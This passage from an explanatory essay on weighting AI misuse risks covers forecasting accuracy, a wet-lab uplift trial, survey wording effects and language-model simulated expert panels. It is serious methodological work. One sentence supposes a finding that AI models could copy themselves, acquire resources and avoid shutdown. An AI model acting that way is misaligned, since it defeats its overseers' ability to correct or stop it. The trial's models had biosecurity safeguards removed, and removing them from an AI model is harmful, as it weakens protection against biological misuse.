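On climate technology, the experts were too optimistic, and more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which happened to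 be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and crude rules do well on such questions. This is a serious problem for checking forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who gives every disaster a probability of zero will have an almost perfect record until one happens. The participants' combined median did much better than the typical individual, but there was no sign that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

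The Institute also tested whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with beliefs about long-run risks such as extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give an organiser almost no basis for using short-term accuracy to decide whose risk weights to trust. The next questions come due in 2030 and may be more informative because they cover longer periods.

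Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees some promise in forecasting smaller losses of money or lives from AI, because people can observe them and they may be informative about larger ones. One reason to doubt this is that LEAP's forecasters expected a disaster with 50 deaths to come mostly from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, so a good record on small disasters would mainly show skill at judging those causes.

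### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Experiments can directly test one step of the argument, that language models help novices with laboratory work. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test this. It gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories to carry genes. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

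Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of participants in each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
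|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters were clearly the most accurate on how many novices would succeed, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues consider this ranking robust, although the panels were small and the gaps between them are somewhat noisy. But a risk weight depends on the difference AI makes, and the superforecasters' median forecasts of that difference were only 2 points better than the virologists'. The virologists' main mistake was expecting novices to do well with or without AI.

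If the trial's groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without language models and four with them. By the usual approximation, those numbers are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 6. The typical forecast of a 15-point rise therefore looks wrong, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Forecasters have underestimated how well AI performs on tests and overestimated how much it helps people. AI scored higher in the tournament than they predicted, and it matched top virologists years earlier than they expected in the 2025 biology survey. In the laboratory trial, it helped less than they predicted. If this pattern holds, experts who treat impressive test scores as a sign of danger will give biology too much weight. But the pattern depends on a single trial of models that are now well over a year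 old, so it would be unwise to subtract a fixed amount from every forecast.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This group was a little less worried about an outbreak, but its members still disagreed widely, and the middle half of their first forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

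The middle half of the full panel's forecasts initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a quartile ratio of 200. The forecasts were much closer together afterwards. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds agreement. Some of it probably does, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. In Dalkey's experiments, seeing other people's answers was enough to bring forecasts closer together, and it did this far more than it improved accuracy. A third group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial's results would have helped separate the two effects.

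The survey's most useful results for setting risk weights are its forecasts that depend on a measurable result. Forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the group with language models succeeded and 5% of the other group did, their median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. An index builder could use these two trial results as the low and high levels of biological capability, and a laboratory could test which level AI has reached. Estimating how likely a novice's success is to lead to an outbreak would still require judgment.

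After learning the first trial's results, the median forecaster expected a 7% success rate with language models in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious, given how badly the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. Another trial could show fairly soon whether the panel had given too much weight to one disappointing result.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

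Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They think a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that human extinction caused by AI has neither. Forecasters must then rely on personal judgment, and a good record on elections or inflation doesn't show that they can judge very rare events well.

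The tournament's results support them on that last point, since forecasters' short-term accuracy didn't help show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. The objection also applies to risk weights, because nobody has shown that good forecasters are better at judging which of two risks is greater. It is weaker against models that break an attack into steps, since researchers can measure some of the steps, as Active Site did.

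Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but has some sympathy for their standard of evidence. Cotra compares science to a court that throws out rumours even when they are informative. The rule lets people with very different starting views agree on what the evidence has established, and relaxing it would probably help opponents of vaccines more than it would help careful AI regulation. But it also slows everyone down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later.

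Researchers may not have that much time with AI. Cotra's example is a randomised trial by METR, which found that the AI tools of early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. The same could happen in a laboratory trial, and then nobody could measure the low level that a risk weight starts from. Cotra still thinks researchers might reach enough agreement in time to support serious technical standards.

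The most practical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies weights even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a testing institute can afford either another laboratory trial or a more realistic cyberattack simulation. Choosing the simulation implies that learning more about cyber offence is worth more for the money than learning more about biology. If the institute refuses to state a weight because the evidence is poor, it still has to choose, and the result may depend on which team has better equipment or a more forceful director. If it does state the weight, other people can at least object to it.

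This reply shows that some weighting is unavoidable, but not that an expert panel's weights are better than equal ones. A panel can also do harm if readers mistake its 0.63 for a measurement. Even an accurate number can be about the wrong thing, as Harford's account of a mainframe computer company suggests. The company's planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Experts could likewise divide the weight sensibly between biology and cyber offence on a list that omits the capability that turns out to matter.

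### Separating evidence from ignorance

Some of the trouble may come from asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a die on which someone has seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this proportion the Belief in a star. At most four sides in six could have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. A probability based only on the sides seen would be one in three.

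Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C) and how certain they are that it won't (N). Whatever remains is ignorance (I), so the three add up to 1. Then

Belief = C,  Plausibility = C + I,  probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], claiming to know almost nothing. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is, which is more useful to argue about.

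The extra questions don't produce better weights, though. Suppose an expert gives biology [0.05, 0.45, 0.50] and cyber [0.02, 0.18, 0.80], for equally severe catastrophes. Both probabilities are 10%, so the two get equal weights. Weighting by Belief would give biology 0.71 of the weight, and weighting by Plausibility would give it 0.40, only because the expert knows less about cyber. The probability formula also assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. That may be fair for a die, but it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which reflects almost no evidence, into a 25% chance of catastrophe.

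Combining experts' answers brings back the problem of choosing an aggregation rule and makes it worse. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one rule gives 0.042 and another 0.03. Lohn concedes that these varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that nobody knows whether people judge Belief more accurately than probability. The aim of using Belief is clearer communication. For a panel on risk weights, the answers about ignorance would be most useful for deciding what to study next.

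### What validation would require

Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson, Lohn and colleagues found no full substitute for comparing a risk model's predictions with real catastrophes, but they suggested several partial tests, which also apply to risk weights.

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the worked example based on SaferAI's pilot, changing the malware success rate from 38% to 72% moved cyber's weight from 0.30 to 0.61, so that input deserves a careful check, while inputs that hardly move the result can stay rough. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. They measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds across every possible order of adding them.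 Both tests show only how a model responds to its own inputs, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about the world.

Partial validation checks one component of a model against outside evidence. For example, researchers would record the model's estimate of how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, run a controlled trial, and compare the two. They would do this before updating the model with the trial's result, since an updated model would naturally match the trial. The Active Site survey came close to this but used forecasters instead of a model.

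Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to list every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they can see which numbers to revise when new information arrives. For example, if an entry states that criminals need a certain level of skill to complete an attack, a documented attack by less skilled people would trigger a review. Workshop participants preferred reviews triggered by such events, or by the release of a much more capable AI model, to updates made only on a fixed schedule. They also thought that no organisation should audit a model it had helped to build. Both proposals need money and staff, and participants worried that AI risk modelling and evaluation already have too little of either to keep up.

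## Whether a repeated study would give the same weights

Two panels can give different weights even when the experts within each panel agree closely. Suppose ten experts end their discussion with biology's weight between 0.60 and 0.65, while ten equally qualified experts end between 0.35 and 0.40. Either result would look precise to someone who saw only that panel. Something like this happened in SaferAI's cyber pilot, where two groups with the same documents diverged. Agreement within one panel is therefore poor evidence of stability, the degree to which a repeated study with different experts, wording or dates would give the same weights.

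Even a large change in the experts' answers leaves the weights the same if it multiplies every risk by the same factor, because that factor cancels out. But if rewording the questions lowered the estimated risk from biology by a factor of only 1.6 relative to cyber, biology's weight would fall from 0.65 to 0.54, and models X and Y would tie.

### How the question is worded

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the best evidence on how wording affects answers, from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Randomly chosen groups received different versions of some questions, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording rather than the people.

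In a 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Part of the gap may be an effect of question order, since the occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other jobs. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

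Another comparison changed only which number the researchers were asked for. Half of them gave the chance that machines would reach this level within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe the same kind of belief, but the 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey had found this kind of effect in all its forecasting questions. The organisers had no clear guidance on which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

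The most worrying result for risk weights is that two groups gave inconsistent estimates of extinction risk. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The other group's median estimate was a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The first question covers every case that the second does, so the second figure should not be higher. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, and the gap between them is about 2.7 times its standard error, calculated from the figures that Grace and colleagues give. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. An organiser who used the medians to divide AI risk between loss of control and everything else would have to give everything else a negative weight.

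Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. If so, a panel that reads a vivid paragraph about engineered viruses and one dry line about hacking may overweight biology, and averaging the panelists' answers would not remove this error. But not every change of wording matters. Showing half the researchers an extra example of what counts as AI safety research barely changed their views on how much priority the field deserved.

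### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of format comes from a survey of American college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Participants first gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". The last row of the table gives the second median divided by the first.

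| | Percentage | "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| AI's share of the total | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, but AI's share of the total hardly changed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants weights rather than absolute risks. But it is only one comparison, and a ratio of medians may not match the ratio in any one person's answers. People may also find it easier to keep a part in proportion to its whole than to compare two separate dangers.

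The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show how much experts would be affected. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training may reduce the effect, and they found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk assigned higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director conceded that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, one of the researchers behind the Institute's LEAP panel wrote that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the results would follow.

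Percentages could distort the weights by discouraging small numbers. Suppose an expert thinks the added risk is 1 in 1,000 for biology and 1 in 100,000 for cyber, which would give biology a weight of 0.99. If the expert dislikes decimals and answers "1%" to both questions, each capability gets a weight of 0.5. The expert can easily write both numbers as "1 in X", but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests expected frequencies for chances below 1%. A panel could estimate how many of 100,000 imagined years would contain a catastrophe, using the same 100,000 for every capability.

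Breaking a risk into routes can also change the answer. People judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of each separate route to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) re-examined this finding. In the original experiments, a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. If organisers listed the routes for biology but not for cyber, a few such people could pull biology's weight down, especially under the geometric mean of odds. They would have little effect on the median.

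Panels also have to choose whether to ask for probabilities or quantities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people five surveys of forecasting questions. In one format, people assigned probabilities to ranges that the researchers had set. In the other, they gave the values they thought the truth had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that the second format measured forecasting skill more consistently from one question to another, but produced more errors and signs of confusion. This result favours the second format for choosing forecasters, but it doesn't show that the same person would give the same answer twice.

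### Who is on the panel

Few studies have asked the same people the same question about AI years apart. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those who gave probabilities for set years (p = 0.03), but not among those who gave years for set probabilities (p = 0.86). With about 25 people in each group, it is hard to tell whether these researchers had changed their minds.

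In a larger comparison, LEAP asked panellists in 2025, and again nine months later, to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

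If the individual changes follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The average change across 264 people would then have a standard error of about 0.05. For a panel of ten it would be 0.28, so the panel's average could easily move as much as LEAP's did even if expert opinion in general had not changed. Each of the two groups in METR's pilot on AI research had about ten people.

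Replacing the members adds more variation. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' median for extinction from AI in the persuasion tournament was 3%, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%. If AI were weighted against another extinction risk fixed at 1%, its weight would be 0.75 at the median and would range from 0.33 to 0.91 across the interval. Quadrupling the number of experts would roughly halve the interval on a logarithmic scale, so its ends would differ by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20, but few projects can find that many specialists.

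The results depend on who is on the panel as well as how many people are on it. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. If one panel drew 30% of its members from that group and the next drew 60%, the average date would be about three years earlier in the second panel, even if nobody changed their mind. Some changes in membership seem to make little difference, however. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of the two used in 2022, and researchers from the original two held very similar views to the full sample.

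People who leave can also change a result, as may have happened when half the biological experts dropped out of the persuasion tournament. LEAP has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so the 264 people in the nine-month comparison are about two thirds of the panel. Organisers can easily check for this effect by comparing the first answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left.

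### Changes between survey waves

The surveys of AI researchers repeated several questions over seven years. The first two rows give the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The third gives the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to beat people at every task.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
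| Machines beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines beat people at every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI safety research deserves more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 13-year shift for tasks between 2022 and 2023 is probably a response to real progress, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. But public attention to AI also rose, and the surveys can't separate the two effects. The forecasts also don't track progress closely. The date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although AI improved a great deal. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates in the newer surveys. The 13-year shift is also smaller than the 17-year gap between the dates obtained by asking for probabilities and by asking for years.

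The two wordings gave very different dates, but both forecasts fell by a similar proportion between 2022 and 2023. Measured from the year of each survey, the forecast for tasks fell from 38 years to 24 (37%), and the forecast for occupations fell from 142 years to 93 (35%). If wording multiplies every answer by a fairly constant factor, a study that keeps its wording can detect change even if its estimates are badly off. But the match may be luck, because between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for tasks fell from 45 years to 38 while the forecast for occupations rose from 120 to 142.

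The median chance of an extremely bad outcome in the table stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Many people probably choose 5% or 10% because they are round numbers, so the median can stay the same while opinions change. A panel that reports only medians may therefore seem more stable than it is.

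The evidence can change while a survey is open, as it did during LEAP's eighth wave. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Two panellists who answered the same question a week apart could have been working from different facts. Organisers who record when each person answered can check whether such news affected the answers, although three days may yield too few responses to tell.

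### Telling evidence from wording

A laboratory trial in which AI gives novices no help is a reason to lower biology's weight, and a new attack method that defenders can't stop is a reason to raise cyber's. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" gives no new information about the world, so it shouldn't change the weights. Some changes of wording do alter the question, such as moving the threshold for a catastrophe from 1 million deaths to a tenth of humanity. Those changes should affect the weights, and a study that found no effect would suggest that the experts had not read the definition.

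Progress in AI doesn't always justify changing the weights. If a weight describes the step from one fixed level of cyber skill to another, a better model gets a higher score but the weight stays the same. The weight should change if the progress provides new evidence about the harm, for example that criminals can't make much use of the new skill. It should also change if the lower level is defined as "today's best model", because that level rises as better models are released.

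A study can separate the two influences by giving a random half of the panel the old wording and the other half the new wording. The biology weights below are invented.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2027 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Biology's weight fell by 0.15 from 2026 to 2027 under either wording, and the new wording lowered it by 0.10 in either year. Organisers who had used only the old wording in 2026 and only the new one in 2027 would have seen the weight fall from 0.60 to 0.35, and might have attributed the whole fall to new evidence. Organisers can also invite some newcomers in 2027 to see whether returning members are repeating what they remember of their first answers.

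Even if the wording stays the same, a fall of 0.15 in a weight could come from fashion or the mood of the news rather than new evidence. A more direct test is to show a new piece of evidence to a random half of the panel before everyone answers. If the weight changes only in that half, the evidence caused the change, though the test doesn't show whether the change was the right size.

Both tests require the exact text of the original question, which published summaries can get wrong. LEAP's panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports that the Institute first presented the average answers as the probability of each scenario, then corrected its report after critics objected. A panellist who expected 30% of the panel to choose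 "slow" would answer 30% whether they were nearly certain of that outcome or thought it barely more likely than not. A second team that worked from the original summary would have asked a different question and could have mistaken the difference in answers for a change of opinion.

### Testing a set of weights

The easiest test is to ask the same experts a few of the questions again a few weeks later. Differences between an expert's two sets of answers show how much that person's judgments vary without good reason. The gap has to be long enough for the experts to forget their numbers but short enough that the evidence stays much the same, and it may be hard to meet both requirements in AI.

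Organisers can also split the panel at random and keep the two halves apart until everyone has given a final answer. Half the difference between their results is a rough estimate of the whole panel's standard error, although splitting the panel into several smaller groups would give a better one. Unlike resampling individuals, this method accounts for panellists influencing one another during discussion. Five people who have persuaded one another no longer provide five separate opinions, so organisers should resample whole groups.

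Randomly assigning experts to different wordings takes more people than most panels have. If experts disagree about a ratio as much as the tournament's participants seem to have disagreed about AI risk and nuclear risk, a study with ten experts per wording could reliably detect the effect of wording only if it changed the ratio by a factor of about nine or more. A small panel does better if each expert answers both versions some weeks apart, in random order. Organisers could also first test the wording on a large group of less specialised people or on language models, if either reacts to it as experts do.

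Resampling the experts, as the MIT team did for its intervals, also shows how much the weights depend on particular experts. With the five experts who estimated capabilities A and B, and the mean of their probabilities, model X leads in 76% of the resampled panels. It leads in every panel that includes expert 5. A third of the panels don't include expert 5, and model Y leads in 70% of those. A second study that did not recruit this expert, or anyone with similar views, would probably reverse the ranking.

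Finally, organisers should name in advance the events that would call for a new study. Otherwise they may be tempted to ask again only when they dislike the weights. They can choose these events by asking the panel how its forecasts would change if each one happened, then working out the effect on the weights, which is a better guide than how alarming the event sounds. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the skeptics gave about a 1% chance that a body such as METR would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview with Karger, such a finding would raise the skeptics' estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. Against a pathogen risk fixed at 1%, AI's weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.50, which clearly justifies a new study. The concerned group started at 25%, or a weight of 0.96, and even doubling its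 estimate would raise the weight only to 0.98.

The events need precise definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already out. Cutting off users after release may matter just as much for an index of misuse risks, but a trigger that mentioned only releases would not have covered it.

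Some repeats should follow a fixed schedule even if no trigger occurs. Karger's model for this is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly collected economists' predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. A regular series of risk weights would include periods without a trigger, and the changes in those periods would show how large a shift has to be before it needs explaining.

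## Language models in place of human experts

Repeating a panel regularly takes a lot of experts' time. In the December 2025 cyber study, the 50 estimates for one scenario took weeks or months. Language models can answer the same questions in minutes. Panels simulated with language models have so far given probabilities close to those of human experts. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, depend heavily on which model is used, and the simulated experts agree with one another more than they should.

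### How a simulated panel works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use language models for every role in a Delphi study. The organisers write personas, which are short descriptions of five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst from an anti-virus laboratory and a compliance officer. Separate copies of one model each take a persona, read the same evidence, and give an estimate with written reasons. Another copy acts as the mediator and summarises the estimates and reasons. The simulated experts then revise their estimates, as a human panel would.

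Lorenz and Fritz repeated the December study's ransomware questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for $11. At that price, organisers can ask again whenever the evidence changes. In another test, they used GPT-5.1 to repeat a survey of ice-sheet experts about rising sea levels. When they added observations made after the original survey, the model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They claim only that a panel can take in new evidence without anyone reconvening it, not that a fall of this size was correct.

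### Predicting hidden test results

Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group with a given AI system will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores and descriptions, and asked for the missing score. On three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other systems' scores.

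The panels did well mainly because they knew which AI systems were stronger. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and describing the benchmark without naming the systems barely improved it. The test therefore shows that the models use relevant evidence about AI systems' test scores. But the experts in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about what such scores mean for real attacks, and predicting another score doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

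The panels' uncertainty estimates were also worse than their score predictions. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the model.

### Agreement with human panels

On the pilot's malware question, the average estimates of the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed from group A's by 12.8. GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from group B, so it was close to only one of the two groups. Both models were furthest from the humans on the third problem, where the models estimated 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. One of the human experts had called this problem tedious rather than difficult, and the models may have missed the distinction.

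On the ransomware questions, both models' probabilities were close to those of the nine human experts, but their quantities were not. The first two rows of the table give median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest test problem, and the other two rows are calculated from them. The weights are based on the assumptions that AI changes only the number of attacks and that biology adds the same amount of harm as GPT-5.1's figures give for cyber.

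| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attacks per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |
| Cyber's weight against biology | | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

An organiser who used only Opus 4.1 would have concluded that biology hardly mattered. Reading the models' written reasons wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both models mentioned the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware gangs, but put very different numbers on them.

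### Why the final spread is too narrow

Changing the persona affects estimates less than changing the model. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points. Running several personas on only one model would therefore show about a ninth of the final difference between models.

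*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern in text labelling. Labels from different personas on one model agreed more closely (about 0.68 to 0.90) than labels from one persona on different models (about 0.48 to 0.64), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

More personas can't correct an error that comes from the model. If σ_m is the standard deviation of the errors that all personas on a model share, and σ_p is that of each persona's own errors, the average of n personas has a standard error of

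√(σ_m² + σ_p²/n)

Suppose σ_m is 4 points and σ_p is 2. Five personas on one model give a standard error of 4.1 points, and a hundred give 4.0. Four models with one persona each give 2.2 if their errors are independent. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, also recommends combining models from several families. It reports little or no gain from using multiple personas, although the tests were small.

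The exchange of views can also remove a correct answer. According to the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid by those who pay, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. A risk model with a separate step for whether the victim pays would then count the 30% twice.

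On Opus 4.1, the persona that had read the question correctly began at $575,000, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was an outlier. This is an example of Dalkey's "pull of the median", here toward estimates based on a misreading. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the models' reasoning records, clarified the wording and ran the question again. Every persona then started within 6% of $550,000.

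Simulated groups seem to agree too easily in other settings too. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each simulated participant a real person's initial answer to a logic puzzle. In the two better-matched comparisons, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

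Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models. Even these measures probably understate the uncertainty, because the models learned from much of the same text.

### Lower estimates in the December 2025 study

Murray and colleagues had also used simulated experts in the December study, with less encouraging results. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five personas, the same questions they had asked the nine human experts. They used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

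These differences multiply. If the model's estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack are both 70% lower than the humans', and its other estimates match theirs, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the human figure. In some cases, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

An organiser might well combine a human panel on biology with a simulated panel on cyber offence. If human panels would have given each capability a weight of 0.5, but the simulated panel underestimated the risk from cyber offence tenfold, the weight for cyber offence would fall to 0.09.

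The bias is difficult to correct because its direction changes. For the same ransomware scenario, Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human experts and Opus 4.1 estimated higher ones. The two studies used different instructions, which may explain some of the reversal.

For some factors, the simulated experts estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder problem would add less risk than one able to solve only an easier problem. This contradicts the question's assumption that the stronger system can solve both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may reflect how relevant each problem was to the attack, or a more accurate assessment of difficulty than their own ranking. The human experts saw all the problems together, which may have made it easier for them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

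One cybersecurity expert checked the simulated estimates, including those for the eight scenarios that had no human panel, for implausible values. This check could catch an absurd figure, but probably not a general tendency to underestimate.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compares models with six professionals who monitor networks for attacks. The models' answers varied less than the humans' and stayed closer to the middle of the scale. The paper recommends using models to pilot a survey, not to replace the experts. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones showed similarly narrow spreads in the two cyber studies.

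### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

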